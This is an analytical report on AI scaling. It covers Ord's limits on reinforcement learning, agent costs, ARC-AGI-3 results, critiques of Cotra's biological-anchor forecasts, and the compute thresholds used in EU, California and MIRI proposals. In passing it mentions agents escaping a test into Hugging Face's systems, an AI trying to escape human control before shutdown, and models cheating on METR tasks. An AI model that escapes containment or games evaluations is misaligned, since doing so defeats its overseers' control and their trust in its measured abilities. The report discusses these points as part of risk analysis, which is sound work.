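A pass-or-fail result carries 1 bit of information, the same as a coin toss, when the model passes half the time. When the model passes 10% of the time, the average falls to 0.47 bits, because a failure is expected and so carries little information. Pretraining on a million tokens would have offered about 3 million bits for the same compute.

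| Kind of training | Most information the model can gain | FLOP per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 3 bits per token | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Long task, model passes 50% of the time | 1 bit per attempt | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Long task, passes 10% or 90% | 0.47 bits per attempt | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Long task, passes 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits per attempt | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |

At best, 10²⁶ FLOP spent on such tasks would yield about 450 million bits, or 56 megabytes.

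These numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A model doesn't keep everything that pretraining offers. At 3 bits per token, DeepSeek-V3's training text offered about 5,500 gigabytes, but its parameters take up only 671. A grader can also give partial credit, which gives the model more information than a pass or fail. And some bits are far more useful than others, since learning whether a program works helps more than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web page. The human genome specifies a very capable learner in only 750 megabytes.

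Ord thinks the lack of information will mainly limit the breadth of what models can do. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that their developers hadn't thought about. Reinforcement learning can take a system far beyond human level at one task without making it better at others. One DeepMind program, for example, was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses.

### What would the next jump cost?

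In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the returns from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, giving o1 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

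Developers accepted these poor returns because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises total compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount, an increase of 9%. But xAI indicated that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In that case, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining amount, which is 5.5 times as much compute.

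Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord roughly estimates that an improvement of the same size would take 1,000 times as much inference compute, or a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. For Grok 4, a million-fold increase would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five whole data centres. He concluded in November 2025 that there might be another jump or two in reasoning ability before this kind of scaling became too expensive.

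Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord relies on a few points from charts without numbers on one axis. Better methods can also change how fast performance improves with compute. In one study, at a much smaller scale than o1, performance improved more than twice as fast with a newer reinforcement learning method as with an older one.

If developers doubled the slope on OpenAI's charts, an equal step would take 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning instead of a million times as much. Half of Grok 4's training compute is about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using 1,000 times that, or 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would occupy all the world's AI chips for about six months. So even if Epoch AI is right about the slope, developers probably can't get another such step just by doing more of the same reinforcement learning.

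Models have nevertheless kept improving. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, so their gains can't have come from enormous increases in training compute. They may have come from better tasks and data, or from longer reasoning, which Ord expected to produce most future gains.

Longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord uses a METR chart to estimate what an AI agent costs per hour of human work it replaces. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour at its cheapest. It cost about $350 an hour on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the longest it could complete 50% of the time. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. GPT-5 went from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour ones. Ord considers this moderate evidence that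 the hourly cost is rising as agents take on longer tasks, but he suspects that METR's price estimates for the OpenAI models were too high.

Epoch AI's main answer is that the cost of a given ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which would reduce o3's $350 to between $35 and $70 within a year. The true fall may be slower, since distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

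Both could be right, because each new ability may be expensive at first and become cheap a year or two later. A high price also matters less if the work is worth more. A commenter in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* doubts that a task twice as long is only twice as valuable, which is what a constant hourly wage would imply.

AI research is one area where agents may still be poor value for money. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that people put in about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models that METR tested on the same problem contributed little, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

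### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum essay, lists planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalising and reliability. It says that language models have made no progress on any of them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests several of these abilities. Its turn-based games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it.

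People can solve every game. The best AI model scored 0.50% at first, but the score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on whether it finishes, so the model didn't necessarily fail 99.5% of the games. A model that finishes a level with ten times as many actions as the human standard gets only about 1% for it.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats as the fair comparison between companies. In that setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a setup with memory features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense the record when it gets long.

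Memory made more difference than extra thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" in the setup with OpenAI's memory features. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model got past the first level of one game in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. So some failures that look like a lack of intelligence are failures of memory, which ordinary software can fix.

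ARC Prize had expected AI to still need more actions than people even after it could solve the games. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person in tests with about 500 members of the public. This result is good evidence against the idea that language models can learn something new only from huge numbers of examples, though Astra had already trained on far more text than any person could read.

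Astra also wrote itself a shorthand for the objects in each game and how they behaved, and used it to plan several moves ahead. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models, so Astra built a simple version of what LeCun and Marcus had both said was missing. Marcus took this as vindication, according to a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He has a point that symbols are useful, but in the standard setup nobody gave Astra a separate system for handling them, which weakens the case that developers need to replace the network or add much to it.

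ARC-AGI-3 provides weaker evidence against LeCun's objection about the physical world. In its games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a fixed goal. A system that can work out the rules of a small game may still be unable to clear a kitchen table. ARC Prize says that the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

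He has also said that language models have enormous memories but can't invent new solutions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. If the proof combines known ideas in a new way, combining known ideas can achieve a great deal.

### Reliability and practice for the test

Doubters can accept these results and still question how far they carry over to real work. Small mistakes add up over long tasks. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and never notices its errors, completes the whole task only 37% of the time. Infobae's columnist, who builds AI systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model taking ten steps by itself would get lost. Programmers have since dealt with some of these failures by adding rules outside the model. This works best when a program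 can detect the mistake, such as when code fails a test.

Sutskever illustrates how uneven models are by describing one that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. He suspects companies design their reinforcement learning around the tests they want to do well on. ARC Prize keeps its scored games secret but publishes others like them, and a developer could make thousands more for practice. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's improvement came from such practice.

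If Ord is right about breadth, high scores on tests that companies prepare for are weaker evidence of ability at other tasks than they used to be. Hong's trial of six models on real work fits that view. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of AGI based on benchmarks, but it doesn't show that there is anything language models can't learn if a company decides to train them for it.

### If the doubters are right

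Language models could stop well short of AGI and still cause mass harm. LeCun doubts that they can endanger humanity, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In October he blamed the recent AI security incidents on companies' inexperience with cybersecurity, and said that AI mostly combines and repeats what people already know, as 곽 (2026) reports in *지미 리 “소버린 AI 핵심은 ‘모델’ 아닌 ‘운영’”*. Poor engineering may explain why agents got out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, but it doesn't make them less able to break in. Known ways of attacking software or making a pathogen can also be dangerous enough without new ideas.

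Poor reliability also protects against some dangers less than others. An attacker whose AI succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts can keep trying. An AI trying to escape human control might have only one chance, because people who caught it would shut it down. If unreliability is hard to fix, it should reduce the risk of losing control much more than the risk of attacks.

The gap LeCun describes could be an important protection too. An AI that can't handle the physical world would still need people to run power stations and make chips, which rules out Byrnes's scenario of robots that build more robots. That protection would last only until someone developed a good enough world model. LeCun thinks that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. Language models that fall short of AGI could still help researchers get there sooner, since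 they already do part of the work of AI research.

A stall would show that adding hardware isn't enough to fix present methods, but not that better methods need more hardware than exists. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that AlexNet's developers used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips of the kind available in 2017. He thinks research needs a fair amount of compute but not necessarily the largest cluster in the world. LeCun and Sutton want to change what AI learns from, and neither has shown how much compute that would take. Learning from video could take a great deal of compute, but by LeCun's figures, a four-year-old has seen only about as much data as developers already train a language model on.

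## How have forecasts based on compute fared?

Several researchers have tried to calculate how much compute a very powerful AI would need and when developers will have it. The best-known attempt, from 2020, gave even odds that developers would have enough by about 2052. Many forecasters now think that is too late, mainly because methods improved faster than the forecast assumed. But nobody has built such an AI, so researchers have been able to check only the assumptions about growth, not the guess about how much compute is enough.

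### Guessing the requirement from biology

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. She defined TAI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She started from several biological quantities, which she called anchors, turned each into a range of possible compute requirements, and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

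The anchors she trusts most start from Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra multiplied it by ten, because she expected an engineer's network to be less efficient than a brain. Built like the networks of 2020, a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at human speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Its training compute is then

FLOP per second of experience × seconds per try × number of tries.

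A try lasts as long as it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Cotra calls this duration the effective horizon length. A trainer can judge a guess at the next word immediately, but might need a year to judge whether a model has learned a new profession. She considered any length from one second to 32 years plausible, and called the choice of length her biggest source of uncertainty. The number of tries grows with the number of parameters, but a little more slowly.

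In her medium case, the typical try lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Her median for the total implies roughly 10¹⁴ tries:

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She then raised the median again, to about 10²⁸, because she reasoned that if a small training run were enough, some company would probably have done it already.

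For the evolution anchor, she estimated the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons appeared. Most of it comes from creatures with tiny nervous systems, so she assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
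| Lifetime | AI learns about a thousandth as efficiently as a person | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, tries of up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, tries of a year or more | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, tries of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, tries of 9 hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
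| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, thinks the evolution anchor could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, which makes it less convincing as the safe upper limit people often take it to be. The estimate includes only the computation that happened inside brains, but anyone who reran evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in.

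### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then projected how quickly effective compute would grow as companies spent more, chips became cheaper and methods improved. In this projection, transformative AI becomes affordable when effective compute reaches the requirement. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 post *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance of this by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

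The forecast depended on decades of growth. Karnofsky estimated in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the necessary training run would have cost around a million trillion dollars at the time of writing, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra herself warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux".

A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor asks for about 10¹¹ times as much. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes

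ln 10¹¹ / ln 3.6 ≈ 20 years,

which gives 2040. Cotra's median was later, partly because she expected spending to level off at a fixed share of the economy and partly because some of her anchors were much higher.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the brain is only one design, and that its compute is a poor guide to what a different design needs. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used an estimate of the brain's computing power to forecast human-level AI for about 2010.

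Yudkowsky also doubted that researchers make progress mainly by cutting the compute they need by a steady percentage. Alexander's 2022 post quotes Yudkowsky's challenge to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power but only the technology of 2006. That multiple is about what a decade of progress would save if the compute needed halved roughly every three years. In 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers, and 16 times the hardware would not have given them the method they lacked.

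Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targets assumptions Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make. He had said in his earlier summary that someone might find a far more efficient way to train AI, and that he thought the estimates were more likely to be too high than too low. Cotra was estimating how much compute crude training would need, and a better method could only reduce that amount.

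That argument is a good reason to treat the anchors as rough ceilings, although even a ceiling assumes that crude training would work at some scale. It doesn't justify citing 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP as proof that existing hardware is too weak. If a different design could need far less compute, the anchors can't rule out the better-methods claim.

### The growth rate was wrong

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Using Epoch AI's data, he reports that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold Cotra had expected. Over six years, that compounds to a factor of about 1.5 million instead of about 2,200. (Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹.)

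Most of the error came from algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better methods would make compute about 1.3 times as useful each year, and Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. Her expectations for spending and chip prices were close, though she left out the trend towards longer training runs. By these numbers, the actual training compute of the largest models grew 3.6-fold a year, where her assumptions imply about 2.8. (The 3.6 here is a coincidence. It measures actual compute, while Cotra's 3.6 was for effective compute.)

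She based her rate for algorithmic progress mainly on the 1.7-fold yearly gain that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. She then lowered it because, she argued, researchers can aim directly at a benchmark like AlexNet's but could not yet do so for transformative AI. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development. The new figures moved Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030. The rough calculation above gives a similar date of 2031, because with growth of 10.7-fold a year, the gap between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor closes in just under 11 years.

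These corrected dates depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. The same gap closes in 2035 if the rate is Patel and Han's 1.57-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and in 2028 if it is the 6-fold from Ho and colleagues' 2025 study. Actual compute has also grown less regularly than it appears to. Growth of 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 would put a leading model of 2026 at nearly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of Anthropic's took less than 10²⁶.

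### Does the method deserve credit?

Alexander thinks Cotra's method nearly worked, since correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to what forecasters now expect. He adds that the strange anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the estimate barely changes if only the medium-horizon anchor is kept.

One critic of the review replied that this defends a method whose inputs nobody could have known. Estimates that multiply several guesses work when each guess is nearly right. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, the product doesn't either. The critic argues that averaging several such products doesn't help, since the same process produced them all.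 The computing power of nematodes has no obvious bearing on how much compute an AI needs, and the critic thinks its inclusion should have made readers suspicious of everything else.

Another reader recalled adjusting the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to more plausible values and getting a median of about 2030. This is evidence for the method if those inputs were knowable in 2020, but evidence against it if equally reasonable people could have got 2030 or 2050 from the same spreadsheet.

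The critic seems right about the requirement and too harsh about the growth rates. Anyone can check forecasts of growth in compute and efficiency against records, but no comparable record exists for the requirement because no one has reached it. Some people saw the weak point in the growth forecasts early. According to Alexander, the blogger nostalgebraist warned that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image recognition. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that progress would be faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast.

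The outcome is also not yet known. Alexander says that Crox's forecast of 2030 "matches the current vibes", but this only compares it with other expectations. He and the critic also disagree about whether the change of method that Yudkowsky predicted has happened. The critic counts the reasoning models of 2024 as that change, but Alexander considers them too small a change to overturn the forecasting model.

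### Have current chips reached any of the anchors?

Alexander's point that the choice of anchor hardly matters applies to predicting dates. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a 1,000-fold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only about three years. But the same error matters a great deal when judging whether today's chips are enough.

All the AI chips of late 2026 could supply about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Cotra's requirements assume 2020 methods, so a fair comparison requires multiplying that figure by the gains from six years of algorithmic progress. The table shows the results for four rates of progress from earlier in the report.

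| Yearly gain from better methods and data | Gain over six years | Effective compute (FLOP) | Anchors with a lower median | Their total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times (Patel and Han) | 15 | 2 × 10³⁰ | Lifetime | 5% |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 730 | 10³² | Also short horizon | 25% |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 47,000 | 7 × 10³³ | Also genome | 35% |
| 10 times (Ho's own guess) | 1 million | 1.4 × 10³⁵ | Also medium horizon | 65% |

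The last column is not the chance that current compute is enough. If an anchor is right, passing its median gives only about even odds of having enough compute, and if a higher anchor is right, there is still some chance that less than its median would be enough. The table also assumes that one project could use every chip. Still, someone who accepts Cotra's probabilities could call the scale-up claim unlikely or more likely than not, depending entirely on the rate of algorithmic progress they assume.

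Developers have already tested the lifetime anchor, the lowest of Cotra's anchors. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the anchor's median. Grok 4 did not transform the world, which is evidence against the anchor, but not decisive evidence, because Cotra allowed for a long tail of higher requirements.

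All of these numbers concern AI that could transform the whole economy. They are not evidence that AI needs as much compute to help with attacks, and models trained with far less already break into software.

### An upper bound from scaling laws

In 2023, Barnett, Besiroglu and their colleagues at Epoch AI built a model based on the Chinchilla formula rather than on biology. It estimates how much compute it would take to train an AI whose scientific papers an expert couldn't tell from a human's. An AI that good at imitation could do the scientific work itself. The estimate is therefore a soft upper bound, because an AI might do useful science without imitating scientists so closely, or someone might find a method that needs less compute.

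In a simplified version of the calculation, a perfect judge reads a text and compares how likely a person and the model would be to write each token. On average, each human-written token gives the judge evidence equal to the model's reducible error. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs ln 10, or about 2.3, units of evidence. By the constants published in 2022, Chinchilla's reducible error is 0.247, so the judge needs about 9 tokens. In an internal poll, Epoch AI's staff guessed that a person needs about 53 times as many tokens as a perfect judge, or about 500 in Chinchilla's case.

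A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. To keep a human judge from reaching those odds before the end, the model needs a reducible error of at most

53 × 2.3 / 5,600 ≈ 0.022.

The scaling formula then gives the training compute, assuming the developer splits it optimally between parameters and text. The next table applies the three sets of constants from earlier in the report. Its figures are illustrative, and they extrapolate the formula far beyond the data behind it.

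| Constants | Compute for a reducible error of 0.022 (FLOP) | Time on existing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 4 × 10³⁰ | about 7 years on all AI chips |
| Corrected in 2024 | 4 × 10²⁸ | less than a month on all AI chips |
| Refitted in 2026 | 2 × 10²⁷ | about two months on Colossus 2 |

The experiments behind the three rows are almost the same. When researchers fitted the same formula to them more carefully, the estimated computing requirement fell more than a thousandfold, from far more than all the world's hardware could provide to an amount a single site could provide.

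The length of text that the AI has to get right matters even more. Epoch AI used a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. With the 2022 constants, moving from the shortest length to the longest multiplies the required compute by about 10¹³. Patel's Skeptic used the same kind of extrapolation to argue that an AI that could write a paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP.

The Epoch AI team made two adjustments before turning the requirement into a date. They lowered the probability of small requirements, since training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. They also moved the whole range down, because they had calculated an upper bound and wanted a central estimate. They multiplied each figure's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so 10³² became 10³⁰. Their model then gave a median date of 2029, with a 10% chance of a date by 2025 and a 10% chance of one after 2084. They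 warned that these were extrapolations and not their overall view.

A range of almost 60 years accurately reflects how little anyone knew. It also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, because almost anything that happens this century would fit it.

### Forecasts that start from what AI can do

Newer forecasts estimate the compute requirement from the performance of existing models. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built its original forecasting model to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters use METR's time horizons to set the length of task such an AI must be able to complete, then estimate how much effective compute a model needs to reach that length. In a mid-2026 update, the group reported that its timelines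 had shortened slightly.

This is an improvement because it replaces a guess about brains with a trend that anyone can watch, but it still requires a guess about which horizon is long enough. According to Alexander, the group estimated that AI would seriously begin to improve itself at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months.

The trend is also becoming harder to measure. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varies by more than four and a half doublings, depending on how METR treats cheating. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the pace AISI found for cybersecurity tasks, that difference alone would shift a forecast by almost two years.

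The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with good forecasting records, and does not base its forecasts on a compute requirement. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring the AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

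Cotra's original date is therefore still close to what one large panel of experts expects, six years after she published it. Alexander says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and that the current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Differences in definition explain some of the gap. The panel's figures are also opinions, and we can't tell from them whether the experts expect hardware, methods or something else to cause the delay.

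### How uncertainty changes the answer

None of these approaches narrows the compute requirement to within a few orders of magnitude. This uncertainty is not a good reason to dismiss the possibility that current compute is enough, though people often treat it as one. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose the best guess for some dangerous ability is 10²⁸ FLOP, and a developer can use 10²⁷. The developer has a tenth of what the best guess calls for. Now treat the true requirement as a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of σ. The chance that the hardware is enough is

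Φ((27 − 28) / σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the chance is about 16%. With 2.5, it is 34%, although the best guess hasn't moved. The last column shows what happens if the developer has 10²⁹ FLOP instead.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Chance that 10²⁷ FLOP is enough | Chance that 10²⁹ FLOP is enough |
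|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2.5 | 34% | 66% |
| 5 | 42% | 58% |

Greater uncertainty moves both columns towards 50%. It makes current compute more likely to be enough if the best guess of the compute needed is above what exists, and less likely if the best guess is below.

A standard deviation of one order of magnitude implies about a two-thirds chance that the requirement lies within a factor of ten of the best guess. That much confidence is hard to justify when refitting one formula moved a requirement by a factor of more than 1,000 and Cotra's medians span 13 orders of magnitude. A standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude widens the range to a factor of about 300 in either direction, which is still narrower than most of the disagreements described here.

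Training runs that fail to produce the ability are also evidence of how much compute it requires. Suppose developers have already made training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, and none succeeded. With a standard deviation of 2.5, ruling out every requirement below that level cuts the chance that 10²⁷ FLOP is enough from 34% to about 6%. Cotra made the same kind of correction when she reduced the probability of low compute requirements.

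But such failures are evidence only about the methods developers used, so anyone who thinks a better method may appear soon should keep most of the original 34%.

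## What does the uncertainty mean for limits on compute?

Lawmakers who want to limit dangerous AI have to choose a compute threshold even though nobody knows the right one. In the European Union, a developer takes on extra legal duties once a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and in California once it passes 10²⁶. MIRI wants governments to ban training above 10²⁴. The less certain people are about how much compute dangerous AI requires, the lower a cautious limit has to be, and low limits are costly and hard to enforce.

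### Why laws count FLOP

A law would ideally apply to what a model can do, but developers can test for a dangerous ability only after they have trained the model. They can calculate its training compute beforehand from the size of the network and the amount of training text, which they have to plan anyway. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) points out that regulators can also check the figure afterwards, for example against the chip-hours that a cloud company charged for. Tests of ability are harder to use in law, because evaluators have no standard method and can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold spares universities and small companies.

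Pistillo and colleagues recommend using the threshold as a filter. Crossing it should lead to a closer look at the model, which may turn out to be harmless. The EU's AI Act works this way, and it also lets the European Commission change the threshold or include an equally capable model that falls below it.

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much stricter. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The last column of the table shows how quickly the 200,000-chip cluster in Memphis would reach each threshold at 40% of its peak speed.

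| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | What it requires | Time on 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents; the largest companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | 15 days |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 35 hours |
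| MIRI's ban | 10²⁴ | No training | 3.5 hours |
| MIRI's ban on further training of a finished model | 10²³ | No training | 21 minutes |
| MIRI's monitoring | 10²² | Hand over the code and data, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors | 2 minutes |

DeepSeek-V3 falls below the EU's threshold, and GPT-4 is just above it. California's threshold would not cover GPT-4 or, if Anthropic's statement about its training compute is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026. When Pistillo and colleagues wrote their article, no known model had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold at that level was meant for future systems that might be more dangerous, but some of those systems have now been released without crossing it.

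Other proposed bans are less strict than MIRI's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements. Four of the plans include a ban, with thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

### MIRI's gamble

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much training compute superintelligence would take. Scaling laws don't help much, because they predict a model's error rather than its abilities, and they assume that methods and data stay the same.

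MIRI therefore calls its thresholds a gamble. It is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts, and that 10²² FLOP will not be enough even with any better methods people develop illegally afterwards. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It set the ban slightly below the training compute of the leading open models of the time, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which it didn't consider dangerous in this sense. Part of that margin allows for improvements in methods during the year or two that MIRI expected governments to take to adopt the agreement.

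The bell curve used earlier for forecasts also shows why uncertainty pushes the limit down so far. Take the same invented best guess of 10²⁸ FLOP, this time for superintelligence, and suppose that governments will accept a 1% chance that a permitted training run is enough. With a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude, the highest acceptable limit is

10^(28 − 2.33σ) FLOP.

With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, that is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between the EU's threshold and California's. With 2.5 orders of magnitude, it is about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, close to the level at which MIRI would start monitoring.

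The calculation does not account for what developers have already tried. By mid-2025, they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and none was a superintelligence. MIRI's first bet therefore looks fairly safe for the methods of 2025. The second bet is harder to judge because it depends on methods that nobody has found yet.

The agreement therefore also bans research into better methods. Scher and colleagues say such a ban would normally be a bad idea, but they see no alternative because the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, according to the estimate they use. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make them easier for governments to watch.

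Scher and colleagues accept that the whole plan would have serious drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn trade or military secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these drawbacks. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or that an agreement would probably fail, has good reason to disagree.

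One reader warned MIRI that politicians might dismiss a limit so far below existing legal thresholds. The reader also thought lawmakers had based those thresholds on what was politically feasible, not on a safety analysis. MIRI agreed, and said its own post was meant to supply that analysis. But its analysis doesn't produce a number either. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says in a note that the proposed limit on unmonitored chips is twice the level the book called clearly safe.

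### Could inspectors find the chips?

The limit on chips is the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a declared site that inspectors can visit. The purpose is to make an illegal training run impractically slow. At full 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s,

so they would need about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI gets the same answer by assuming 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed, and chips that are busy half the time. At 40% of the 16-bit speed, the run would take five years.

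The arithmetic is right, but a limit on compute protects people only if governments can find the larger clusters. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes, running at 40% of peak speed, would take to reach the threshold for MIRI's ban. The last column combines what Scher and colleagues say about finding these clusters with what Koopmanschap and Barten say.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How easily could governments find the site? |
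|---|---|---|
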